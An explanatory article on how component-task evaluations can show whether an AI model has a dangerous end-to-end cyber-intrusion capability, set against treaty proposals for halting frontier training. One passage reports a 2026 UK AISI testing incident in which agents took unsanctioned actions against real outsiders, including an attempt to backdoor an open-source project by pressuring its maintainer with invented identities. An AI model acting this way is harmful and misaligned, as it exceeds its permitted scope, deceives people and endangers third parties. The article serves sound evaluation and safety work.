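# Component-task evaluations as early evidence of dangerous end-to-end AI capabilities

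## Component tasks, full capabilities and the finding that would trigger a halt

Component-task evaluation tests the parts of a dangerous capability separately to judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system has the whole. To learn whether a model could break into a company's network, an evaluator checks whether it can find an exposed server, write code that exploits a known flaw, and complete each of the other stages of an attack, then infers from the results whether it could carry out the whole attack. Evaluators use this method because a test of the whole capability may be hazardous or slow, or may not exist yet. The inference would matter a great deal if an international agreement obliged states to stop training frontier models (the most capable of their day) as soon as one of them acquired a named capability.

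Suppose such an agreement calls for a halt once an AI system can break into a defended corporate network and take control of it without human help. A panel of experts must decide from test results whether a new model meets that condition. The evaluators divided the intrusion into ten steps and tested each one separately, giving the model whatever the earlier steps would have yielded, such as the address of the right machine or a stolen password. The model passed eight of the ten tests. The evaluators then let it attempt the whole intrusion thirty times in a simulated network, and it never reached the end. The panellists disagree, with one pointing out that the model can do most of an attack and another replying that it has never carried one out.

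Each of the ten tests in this invented file is a *component task*, which tests one part of a larger capability, usually in isolation with the other parts supplied. The thirty attempts are runs of an *end-to-end task*, in which the system must get from the starting conditions to the final goal without help. A *proxy task* is a safe task whose result evaluators treat as evidence of a dangerous capability they do not test directly. It need not be part of the dangerous activity. For example, growing a harmless bacterium can stand in for growing a pathogen. The simulated network is also a proxy for a real one with people watching it, so a test can be both end-to-end and a proxy.

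*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance, including the prompts, tools, computing budget and any fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples). A score depends on both the model and the elicitation, so the same model can score quite differently when the elicitation changes. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in their review of treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, that changing the prompts alone can have a significant effect.

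A *halt finding* is a formal decision, under an international agreement, that the condition for stopping frontier training has been met. It would bind states. Developers already use alert thresholds, which are test scores below the dangerous level that require someone to look closer or take precautions, but these commit a company to its own procedures.

### What failure and success on the parts imply

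If an intrusion requires taking over an administrator's account, a model that cannot do this cannot complete the intrusion, however good it is at everything else. The panel should therefore look first at the two tests the model failed, since those failures could rule out a complete intrusion. The eight passes are not enough to show that the model can carry one out.

Failing a component task shows that a model cannot carry out the whole attack only if two conditions hold. First, the failed step must be necessary for the attack. A list of steps describes one path, and attackers have others. For example, a model that cannot exploit a software flaw may still persuade an employee to hand over a password. Second, the failure must reflect the model rather than the test. Evaluators only observe that the model failed with particular prompts, tools and budget, and it might succeed with different ones.

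Success on the component tasks is weaker evidence about the full capability. If the model had passed all ten tests, the panel could infer the full capability only if the tests covered everything an intrusion requires, and testing steps in isolation leaves things out by design. In a full intrusion, the model would also have to decide which step comes next, notice an hour later that an earlier one went wrong, and go back. By supplying the stolen password, the evaluator also spared the model from working out that it needed to look for one.

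The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues give the example of a model that answers questions about biology but cannot help a non-expert make a weapon. Righetti proposes working backwards from a result that would persuade policymakers and the public to accept something as drastic as a pause. He imagines a randomised controlled trial of whether non-experts could create bioweapons. Such a trial would leave much less to inference than a quiz does, because real people would have to string the steps together. It would also be slow, and no responsible body would let the participants finish the work with a real biological agent, so even this test would have to use a proxy for part of the work.

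In one respect success is more informative than failure, because a capability is easier to demonstrate than to rule out. One verified success shows that the model has the capability. If the model had got through the simulated network once in thirty attempts, the other twenty-nine would only help to estimate how often it succeeds. But a model with a true success rate of 9.5 per cent would still fail thirty independent attempts in a row about one time in twenty (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05), and an attacker who can try again tomorrow may be content with odds of one in ten. That calculation also covers only the setup that the evaluators used. To rule the capability out, they would need grounds for believing that no better prompt, tool or budget, and no route they hadn't thought of, would have changed the result. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, has accordingly stated,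 in a passage that Scholefield and colleagues quote, that evaluations cannot at present serve as a certificate of safety.

When a model demonstrates a full capability, someone must check that no human gave it a hint and that the solution was not in its training data. Some capabilities are also too dangerous for anyone to agree to a demonstration. An evaluator can build a fake company for a model to attack, but cannot let it start an epidemic. For such capabilities, the panel will never receive the only decisive evidence, a full demonstration, and will have to work with partial results.

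How it should treat them depends on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will need to show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted treaty proposals of their own, want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, as firms in other high-risk industries do. Ideally, they would have a developer prove that it understands how its system reaches conclusions. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil concede nobody can do this in practice and fall back on broader risk assessments. The invented file doesn't show whether the model can carry out an intrusion, so a panel reviewing it would not call a halt if policymakers had to prove danger, but might well call one if developers had to prove safety. Changing the rule would probably affect the outcome more than running another ten component tests. The choice of rule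 depends on how bad a false alarm (a halt finding when the full capability is absent) is compared with a miss (no finding although it is present).

### Who would make the finding

Most drafts of an international agreement avoid the panel's problem by limiting something inspectors can count: training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> operations, in a draft by Miotti and Wasil, to 10<sup>25</sup>, ten thousand times higher, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI's draft adds a capability criterion, which covers models expected to exceed GPT-4 (OpenAI's model of 2023), but the group acknowledges that capabilities are hard to predict and that the criterion may be hard to enforce. A framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others would forbid development above a level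 of "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, comes closest to giving the panel a role. It uses compute only as a first filter. Above the compute threshold, AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) or other public bodies would evaluate a model periodically during development, with access to its inner workings. The institutes "should be convinced" that the model poses no unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, some other malfunction or malicious use. If they determine that it does, the states parties must ensure that its development pauses.

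These two provisions put the burden of proof in different places. An institute with the invented file might well be unconvinced that the model is safe but unable to determine that it is dangerous, and the proposal has no rule for that case. Before a capability could trigger a pause, the institutes would also have to decide how much risk it poses, given the safeguards and who might get hold of the model. The pause applies only to the model in question, so a halt to all frontier training, as in the example, would need a further provision.

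Which institute does the testing also matters. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes would have to recognise one another's results, because tests that need deep access and security clearance may be open only to the institute in the developer's own country. American and Chinese testers would then each judge their own country's models, with a national stake in the result. When the proposal was published in 2025, China had no official institute of this kind, although other researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

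*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite course. It is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The draft prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the trained system can do, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They think waiting for test results would be too late, because once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of its successors, which requires more invasive measures.

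Numerical thresholds have an advantage over judgments about whether a model has a capability, which two rival governments could dispute for years. Scher and colleagues argue that quantitative caps prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language, and cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, under which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But a computation threshold doesn't measure capability directly, and it becomes a worse proxy over time. The draft relies on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so after two years a developer could reach it with a ninth of the operations. For this reason, the draft also provides for revising the thresholds and restricts research into better training methods.

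The draft still relies partly on judgements of capability. It would set up a Coalition Technical Body, which could order a pause in a training run, or in a whole class of runs, if monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Such a finding would trigger a limited halt, but the article that creates this power gives no test or standard of proof for it. The United States and China, as the first members of the Executive Council, would each hold a veto over the body's decisions. Inspectors from both countries must also approve in writing the start of any run in the monitored band, so either government could prevent one from starting. If the veto covers pause orders, as its wording suggests, either government could also keep a run going after the technical body had found worrisome capabilities or behaviors.

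The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", for which there can be no end-to-end test. Scher and colleagues use a legal presumption instead. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the parties are to assume that it is aiming at superintelligence, and nobody has to prove what its model can do.

In September 2025, scientists and former political leaders asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, but their appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, did not include a draft agreement.

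### The diplomatic position in late 2026

Governments have not met that deadline yet. At the end of November 2026, no international agreement with a capability-based trigger for halting training was in force, and neither Washington nor Beijing had announced negotiations on one. The two governments do have a dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced in September that the dialogue would meet by November ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements. Apart from the name of the technology, they say nearly the same thing, that the parties will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and establish a channel for incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on training.

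The channel falls short of a trigger because it covers incidents, which have already happened, whereas the panel in the example has to judge what a model could do. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as of mid-November still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Testing is at least on the agenda for AI talks between the United States and China. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. Without common methods, any future panel could have two sets of test results for the same model and no way to compare them. But common methods would not settle which result obliges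 anyone to stop. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next round, which the two countries were preparing through their trade consultations.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding concerns the use of AI systems and does not limit their training. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In the Chinese account,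 Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and for always keeping it under human control.

It is hard to tell how much further the American side would go. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if that meant destroying "trillions of dollars of value". VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which would presumably include a binding halt. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists the unfinished business for that meeting as a set of import duties and a tariff truce.

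## Choosing component tasks that stand for the whole capability

The panel in the example has ten component results because someone divided an intrusion into ten steps. A different division would have produced a different set of results, and perhaps a different finding. How much the panel can learn from the results depends on why the evaluators tested parts instead of the whole intrusion, and how they chose those parts.

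### Why evaluators test parts

Letting a model attack a real company would be the most direct test of whether it can break in, but in most countries that is a crime unless the company has agreed. Evaluators therefore build a *cyber range*, a simulated network where they can let a model attack machines and score the result. A good range takes a lot of work to build. It needs a variety of operating systems, a realistic network layout and the defensive software a company would run, as Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. A puzzle with one vulnerable server is much easier to set up, and an evaluator can run it hundreds of times.

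Component tasks also give information about models that cannot yet complete the whole task. If two models each fail a complete intrusion thirty times, the result doesn't distinguish them, though one may have stalled at the first server and the other at the last password. Evaluators can detect some of this difference by marking checkpoints (verifiable intermediate points), but checkpoints give no information about steps that neither model reached. Testing each step separately does, and it also helps with forecasting. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, notes that nobody can interact with a future model, so evaluators have to infer its abilities from those of existing ones. A government that wants warning before the first successful intrusion therefore needs tests that today's models can partly pass.

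Models also become harder to evaluate safely as they become more capable, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) observes in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an example from its own testing in July 2026. Staff were comparing an existing range with a new one, using a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the contestant must retrieve a hidden piece of data. They ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, AI agents (models that work through many steps using software tools) took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July and stopped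 every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The 17 actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The counts can't be used to rank the two models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI did not establish that it had tested them under matching conditions.

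AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. The access let them download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed the task had no solution within the permitted scope, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

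AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. By 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made all three and could resume most of its evaluation work:

- Staff must justify internet access for each test, where previously it had been the default in cyber testing, and the ranges have finer controls on what an agent can reach.
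- Monitoring built for the purpose watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block an action outside the permitted scope.
- Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, and check that the intended route really does solve the task.

Other testers now work under similar limits. *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* (Dey) reported that Anthropic requires outside organisations to keep models with reduced safeguards in isolated systems, with no internet access by default. In October, American agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance on securing such tests (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance issued in November, cautions against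 relying only on prompts or built-in safeguards to contain a model.

These precautions make full tests safer but somewhat less informative. A model that cannot download a tool may fail an attack it could complete with an ordinary internet connection. According to The Hacker News, AISI concedes that live monitoring has a related problem. Permitted and forbidden actions in a cyber test both look like hacking, so a cautious monitor may block a legitimate step. A panel interpreting an unsuccessful full test from late 2026 would need to know what the agent could reach and what the monitor stopped.

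### From a threat to a set of tasks

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), which offers advice from practitioners, begins evaluation design with threat modelling, or working out who might do what harm and how. Evaluators state the threat, list the routes to it, divide each route into stages and identify the stages that hold attackers back. They then build a task for each of those stages and set a pass mark.

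In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe a threat as a combination of an actor, a means of harm and a target. In their example, an AI system enables someone without technical expertise to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. In the panel's halt condition, the actor is instead the AI system itself, working without human help. If an evaluation starts from the wrong actor, the panel could learn nothing about what the model does alone, even from a careful study of how much it helps a beginner.

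Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, carried out the later steps at Google DeepMind in unusual detail. To list the routes, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded instances of AI use in cyber incidents, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued, along with databases of past attacks. They chose seven patterns that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

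- phishing, or tricking people into giving access;
- malware;
- denial of service, or flooding a system with traffic;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications;
- SQL injection, which slips commands to a database through a web application;
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page;
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that nobody has yet disclosed.

A list drawn from records covers things attackers really do. But the records mostly describe people using AI as an assistant, to research a target or improve a script, and an autonomous system might attack differently. For example, AISI's agent looked for a way into the simulated network through software maintained by people unconnected with the test. Its reasoning was mistaken and the attempt failed, but the evaluators hadn't anticipated that an agent would use its internet access to target outsiders.

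Rodriguez and colleagues divided the routes into the seven stages of the Cyberattack Chain, a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. They then looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as stages that made up at least 10 per cent of an attack's total cost. To estimate these costs, ten security experts at Google studied thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. For each stage, they estimated the days of work and direct expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000.

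| Stage | What the attacker does | Cases with a bottleneck here | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the malicious code or other means of attack | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to gain entry | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% |
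| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines from outside | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys what the attack was for | 5 | 17.6% |

The shares add up to about 100 per cent, so they appear to be averages over all thirteen attacks. With so few cases, a single attack can change an average considerably. Leaving out SolarWinds cuts the mean cost of the final stage from $525,000 to $16,500, and its share from 17.6 to 11 per cent.

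Weaponisation and reconnaissance were the most common bottlenecks, so an evaluator with money for only a few tests might reasonably start there. But a stage that adds little to the cost of an attack can still be indispensable. Installation accounted for only 3.2 per cent of the cost on average, yet without it an attacker may lose access whenever a machine restarts and have to begin again. A stage that is cheap for an expert may also be hard for a model. This matters little for Rodriguez and colleagues' purpose, which was to tell defenders where AI might make attacks cheaper, but it matters more to a panel asking whether a model can carry out an attack without an expert.

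The tasks were 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, an evaluation company, which reduced the risk that solutions had appeared in a model's training data. Some involve a single vulnerable service, some require the model to avoid detection, and others simulate a network in which it must combine several skills. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50: both trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the twelve hard ones. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts on operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), 30 per cent on malware development, 11 per cent on reconnaissance and 6 per cent on exploiting vulnerabilities. Later models have made these scores out of date, but they still illustrate the problem with small samples. The last two rates are consistent with one success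 in nine and one in sixteen and, if so, one more solved challenge would have doubled either.

Rodriguez and colleagues proposed scoring a model by how much it lowered an attacker's costs, but the numerical results they report are solve rates. From these they judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They did not set a pass mark, so readers cannot tell how many more solved challenges would have changed that judgement.

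Goemans and colleagues tie the pass mark to a human standard instead. In their illustration, a model fails a set of vulnerability-discovery tasks if it does not score above the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. This gives the mark a meaning, but that meaning depends on the threat. An apprentice could probably not take over a defended corporate network alone, so outscoring one is not enough to meet the panel's halt condition. A model that falls short of such a low mark is unlikely to manage the harder work. The low mark could also serve as an alert threshold. To treat success as evidence of the full capability, evaluators would have to set the mark at the level the intrusion requires.

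### The argument from failed tasks to inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Regulators and engineers use safety cases in nuclear energy, aviation and other industries. The template by Goemans and colleagues is for a developer that wants to deploy a model and argues that the model lacks dangerous cyber abilities even without safeguards.

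The argument starts with the broad claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then divides it into claims that the model does not enable particular actors to do particular kinds of harm. For each of these narrower claims, the developer chooses proxy tasks and reports how the model performed on them. The model might work alone, with a human supervising, or as an assistant to a person.

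Two kinds of inference connect the levels. *Decomposition* replaces a claim with smaller claims about its parts. For example, a developer might argue that there is no cyber risk because none of the listed threats presents one, which holds only if the list is complete. *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. A developer might argue that a model is poor at finding vulnerabilities in real systems because it fails test tasks that involve finding them. This argument requires the tasks and test conditions to represent the real work. Goemans and colleagues have developers write these conditions into the safety case as claims that need their own support, such as expert opinion or experiments with people of known skill. Goemans and colleagues also list *defeaters*, reasons why the evidence might not support the claim.

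The workflow in *Declare and Justify* also starts with the ways a system could cause harm, then derives proxy tasks for measuring whether it could. Evaluators who use it assume that they have thought of every serious threat, that success on the proxies tracks the dangerous ability, and that elicitation has brought out what the model can do. To make forecasts about future models, they must also assume that lesser abilities which tests can detect will appear before the dangerous one does. The paper argues that effective regulation requires evaluators to make such assumptions explicit. Members of a halt panel who disagree about a score could then at least find out which assumption they disagree about.

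Goemans and colleagues reduce the work by testing only the threats that require the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a system that cannot carry out these threats is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. This assumes that models acquire abilities in roughly the order of their difficulty for people. But Gemini 2.0 Flash failed half of DeepMind's easy challenges and solved a hard one. That single success could be due to luck or a badly graded challenge, but it is a reason to check this assumption before relying on it.

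They acknowledge that the proxy tasks do not cover attacks unlike any in the past. The template relies on monitoring after release to catch these, with a promise to revise the safety case if something new turns up. That may be acceptable for deploying a model that the developer can withdraw. It would help a panel deciding about training very little, because such monitoring produces evidence only once people are using the model.

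If the model beats the apprentice, the developer can no longer use this argument for safety and must find another, perhaps one about safeguards. A failed safety case would justify a halt only if the agreement put the burden of proof on developers, because the failure does not show that the model can carry out an attack.

### Ways in which the tasks can mislead

Some faults in a set of tasks make a model look less capable than it is, which can cause the panel to miss a dangerous capability. For example, if evaluators overlook a route, the model may fail a step that it could have avoided by taking that route. Evaluators can never show that they have listed every route, but they can ask outsiders to look for others and watch which routes agents try when left to choose.

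Weak elicitation has the same effect. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 30 interactions per challenge, each limited to a single command, and used its default settings, though they did try both their own supporting software and the vendor's. The most persistent agent in AISI's incident pursued one plan for 34 hours. An attacker will not stop at 30 commands, so a failure under that limit is weak evidence of what a patient attacker could get from the same model. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on good practice, advises developers to fine-tune the model for following instructions and using tools, test a version that does not refuse requests, give it good supporting software, and publish enough detail for outsiders to judge the effort. AISI's faulty prompts show that the task needs checking too, because an agent that believes no legitimate solution exists may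 fail, or do something else entirely, for reasons unrelated to its skill.

Other faults make a model look more capable than it is, which can cause a false alarm. One is giving the model the stolen password. In a real intrusion, the attacker might have to find it in one line of a long configuration file on the fourth machine they search. A fairer task would supply the whole file or, better, whatever the model itself had collected in the previous stage. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend noisy data and limited information because real attackers have to cope with both.

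Many component tasks also lack defenders. Ghanem lists the poor representation of defensive monitoring as a weakness of capture-the-flag exercises, and AISI designed its ranges partly to correct this. In an undefended exercise, a model can scan every machine and try a thousand passwords without consequence. In a company with a competent security team, the same behaviour might get the attack stopped in its first hour. A separate test of evasion only partly solves the problem, because a model that can hide when that is the task may still be easy to detect when its task is to break in.

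If a set of tasks doesn't test planning or recovery at all, adding more tasks of the same kind is less likely to fix that than any other fault. Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed through simple syntax errors, such as using the wrong option in a command, which were especially damaging in tasks with several steps. It also fell back on generic strategies, or kept trying small variations of something that did not work. These weaknesses appear across the stages of an attack, so evaluators would not have found them by listing the stages. Evaluators can test recovery by, for example, supplying a password that no longer works and seeing whether the model notices and looks for another. They can also join two or three stages without saying where one ends and the next begins, which tests some planning with less effort than a full range.

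Even flawless success on a component task is limited evidence. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a completed task as a lower bound on what the system can do, but adds that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. For the panel, this means it is unclear how far an ability shown on its tasks carries over to the rest of the intrusion.

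### A checklist for the panel

Failing one component task rules out the whole capability only if every route to it requires that step. For successes to count as evidence of the capability, they need to cover all the steps of just one route.

A task tests something necessary for the capability, and failure on it counts against the whole, if:

1. every route that the evaluators and outside experts could find passes through the step, including routes that go through people or suppliers;
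2. a person has solved the task by the intended route, with the tools the model had;
3. the model still fails after strong elicitation, with refusals removed and a budget that a real attacker could afford;
4. the pass mark is no higher than the step demands in a real attack.

Success on a set of tasks is jointly sufficient evidence of the capability only if:

1. the tasks cover every stage of at least one complete route, including the stages that human experts find cheap;
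2. each task starts from what the model would really have at that point, with nothing found or sorted for it;
3. the defenders named in the threat are present and can respond;
4. some tasks make the model choose its next step, notice a mistake and go back;
5. the pass mark for each stage is at least as high as a real attack demands, and the scores, once combined, imply a realistic chance of completing every stage in one attempt.

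## Calculating the chance of full success from component scores

The panel wants to use the ten component scores to estimate the chance that the model completes the whole intrusion. Multiplying the scores gives an estimate, but it can be far too high or far too low, depending on how the steps affect one another and what happens after a mistake.

### The chain rule and the independence shortcut

Suppose the intrusion follows a single route of ten steps. The chance of completing it is exactly

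P(full success) = c<sub>1</sub> × c<sub>2</sub> × … × c<sub>10</sub>,

where each c is a *conditional success rate*, the share of runs that complete a step among those that reached it. If 40 of 100 runs complete the first step, 20 of those complete the second and 5 of those the third, the rates are 40, 50 and 25 per cent. Their product is 5 per cent, the share of runs that got through all three. This chain rule needs no assumption about how the steps are related, because each rate counts only runs that arrived at the step in whatever state the earlier steps had left them.

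A component task measures the success rate from a starting point that an evaluator prepared. The usual shortcut for estimating the chance of full success is to multiply these rates, which assumes that success at a step does not depend on how the earlier steps went. Small differences in component scores then become large differences in the estimate. The table assumes that every step has the same success rate.

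| Success rate per step | Full success, 10 steps | Full success, 32 steps | Chance that thirty 32-step runs all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.08% | 98% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 82% | 52% | close to zero |

If the success rate per step rises from 80 to 95 per cent over successive models, a test of thirty full runs goes from almost certainly showing no successes to almost certainly showing at least one. Someone who watched only the full tests would think that the capability had appeared suddenly. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why small reductions in an agent's error rate can look like "emergent" abilities, which makes future models hard to predict.

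The same arithmetic applies to the panel's file, in which the model passed eight steps and failed two. Suppose it completes each of the eight 95 per cent of the time and each of the two 20 per cent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 2.7 per cent chance of full success, and a model with that chance would fail thirty full runs in a row about 45 per cent of the time. The thirty failures therefore do not show that the model is far from the capability. If its successor completed each of the two weak steps 60 per cent of the time and did no better on the other eight, the chance of full success would rise to 24 per cent.

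### Bounds that do not need independence

Steps often succeed or fail together, in which case multiplying their scores can underestimate the chance of full success. Suppose half of all companies have poor security throughout, and a model can complete every step of an attack on those companies but none on the rest. It would score 50 per cent on each of the ten component tasks. Multiplying the scores gives a chance of about one in a thousand, but the model would break into half the companies it attacked. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step version. If one hidden cause decides both steps and is favourable with probability r, the chance of completing both is r, whereas treating the steps as independent gives r<sup>2</sup>.

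Steps can also interfere with each other. A model with a fixed computing budget may do well on the early steps only by using compute it needs for the later ones, and the chance of full success is then lower than the product of the component scores.

The panel can calculate a floor and a ceiling for the chance of full success without knowing how the steps are related. The chance is lowest when each failure spoils a different run, so the floor is 1 minus the sum of the failure rates, or zero if that is negative. The chance is highest when the other steps fail only in runs where the weakest step also fails, so the ceiling is the weakest step's success rate. For ten steps with success rates of 95 per cent each, the floor is 50 per cent and the ceiling is 95 per cent, while the estimate assuming independence is about 60 per cent. For 32 such steps, the failure rates add up to 160 per cent, so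 the floor is zero and the calculation rules out only chances above 95 per cent.

These bounds are reliable only if the component tests reproduced the conditions of the attack. Suppose the model scores 95 per cent on each of ten steps when an evaluator gives it a clean starting point, but would score only 80 per cent using the cluttered information it had collected itself. The panel would calculate a floor of 50 per cent, while the true chance, if the steps were independent, would be 11 per cent. The ceiling would still be valid, because the true rate of the weakest step can only be lower than the measured one, but it would be higher than it should be. The ceiling fails when a test is harder than the attack, as with Rodriguez and colleagues' limit of 30 commands, or when the scores come from single attempts and the attacker can try again.

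### Retries

If each of ten steps succeeds 70 per cent of the time, all ten succeed 3 per cent of the time. With three independent tries at each step, all three tries fail with probability 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or 2.7 per cent, so each step succeeds 97.3 per cent of the time and all ten succeed 76 per cent of the time. A panel that multiplied single-try scores here would underestimate the chance of full success by a factor of about 27.

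This calculation assumes that each try is independent of the others. But a model that scores 70 per cent might always solve seven in ten variants of the step and never solve the other three, in which case further tries add nothing. Real agents fall in between, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results from an American organisation that measures what AI agents can do. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded in half its tries at the mixed tasks, its overall score would be 50 per cent. Three tries would raise that to 87.5 per cent if they were independent, but to only 62.5 per cent on this pattern.

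The model must also notice that it has failed. If it misses half its failures in the ten-step example, and each missed failure ruins the run because the model carries on with, say, an incomplete map of the network, the chance of full success with up to three tries per step falls from 76 per cent to 14 per cent. Whether a failure is visible depends partly on the task. A rejected password is obvious at once, but a search that missed the important server looks like one that found everything. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports, based on transcripts of failed runs, that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat unsuccessful actions. The agents still struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to go looking for relevant information.

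In an intrusion, a failure that the model notices may also alert the defenders. If each failed try has a one-in-five chance of leading the security team to shut the intruder out for good, the chance of completing all ten steps falls from 76 to 38 per cent. To work out how much retries help, an evaluator therefore needs to know the consequences of a failed try, which a component task without defenders cannot measure.

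The amount of progress lost after a failure matters even more in a long campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues compare two extremes for an attack of k steps, each with a small success probability p, when the attacker can make B attempts in total, each at a single step. If every failure makes the attacker start over, the chance of finishing is roughly B × p<sup>k</sup>. If the attacker keeps every completed step, it is roughly (Bp)<sup>k</sup>/k!. For a four-step attack, doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance of finishing in the first case and multiplies it by sixteen in the second. An intruder who loses access to a network but still has its passwords and a map of its machines is somewhere between the two.

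Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a record of forty failures, ten at each of four steps. They calculate how many attempts an attacker could make while the record still supports, with 97.5 per cent confidence, a claim that the chance of completing the attack is at most 1 per cent. The limit is 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress (185 with a computer-assisted proof), but only 10 if progress is kept. Ten attempts at a four-step attack is two or three per step, and a determined attacker would make more.

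Even those figures depend on the assumption that an agent never does better in a real attack than it did from the evaluator's prepared starting points, whatever happened earlier in the attack. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the component tests do not check this assumption. Experiments that compared multiplied scores with full runs provide some evidence against it.

### Estimates from checkpoints

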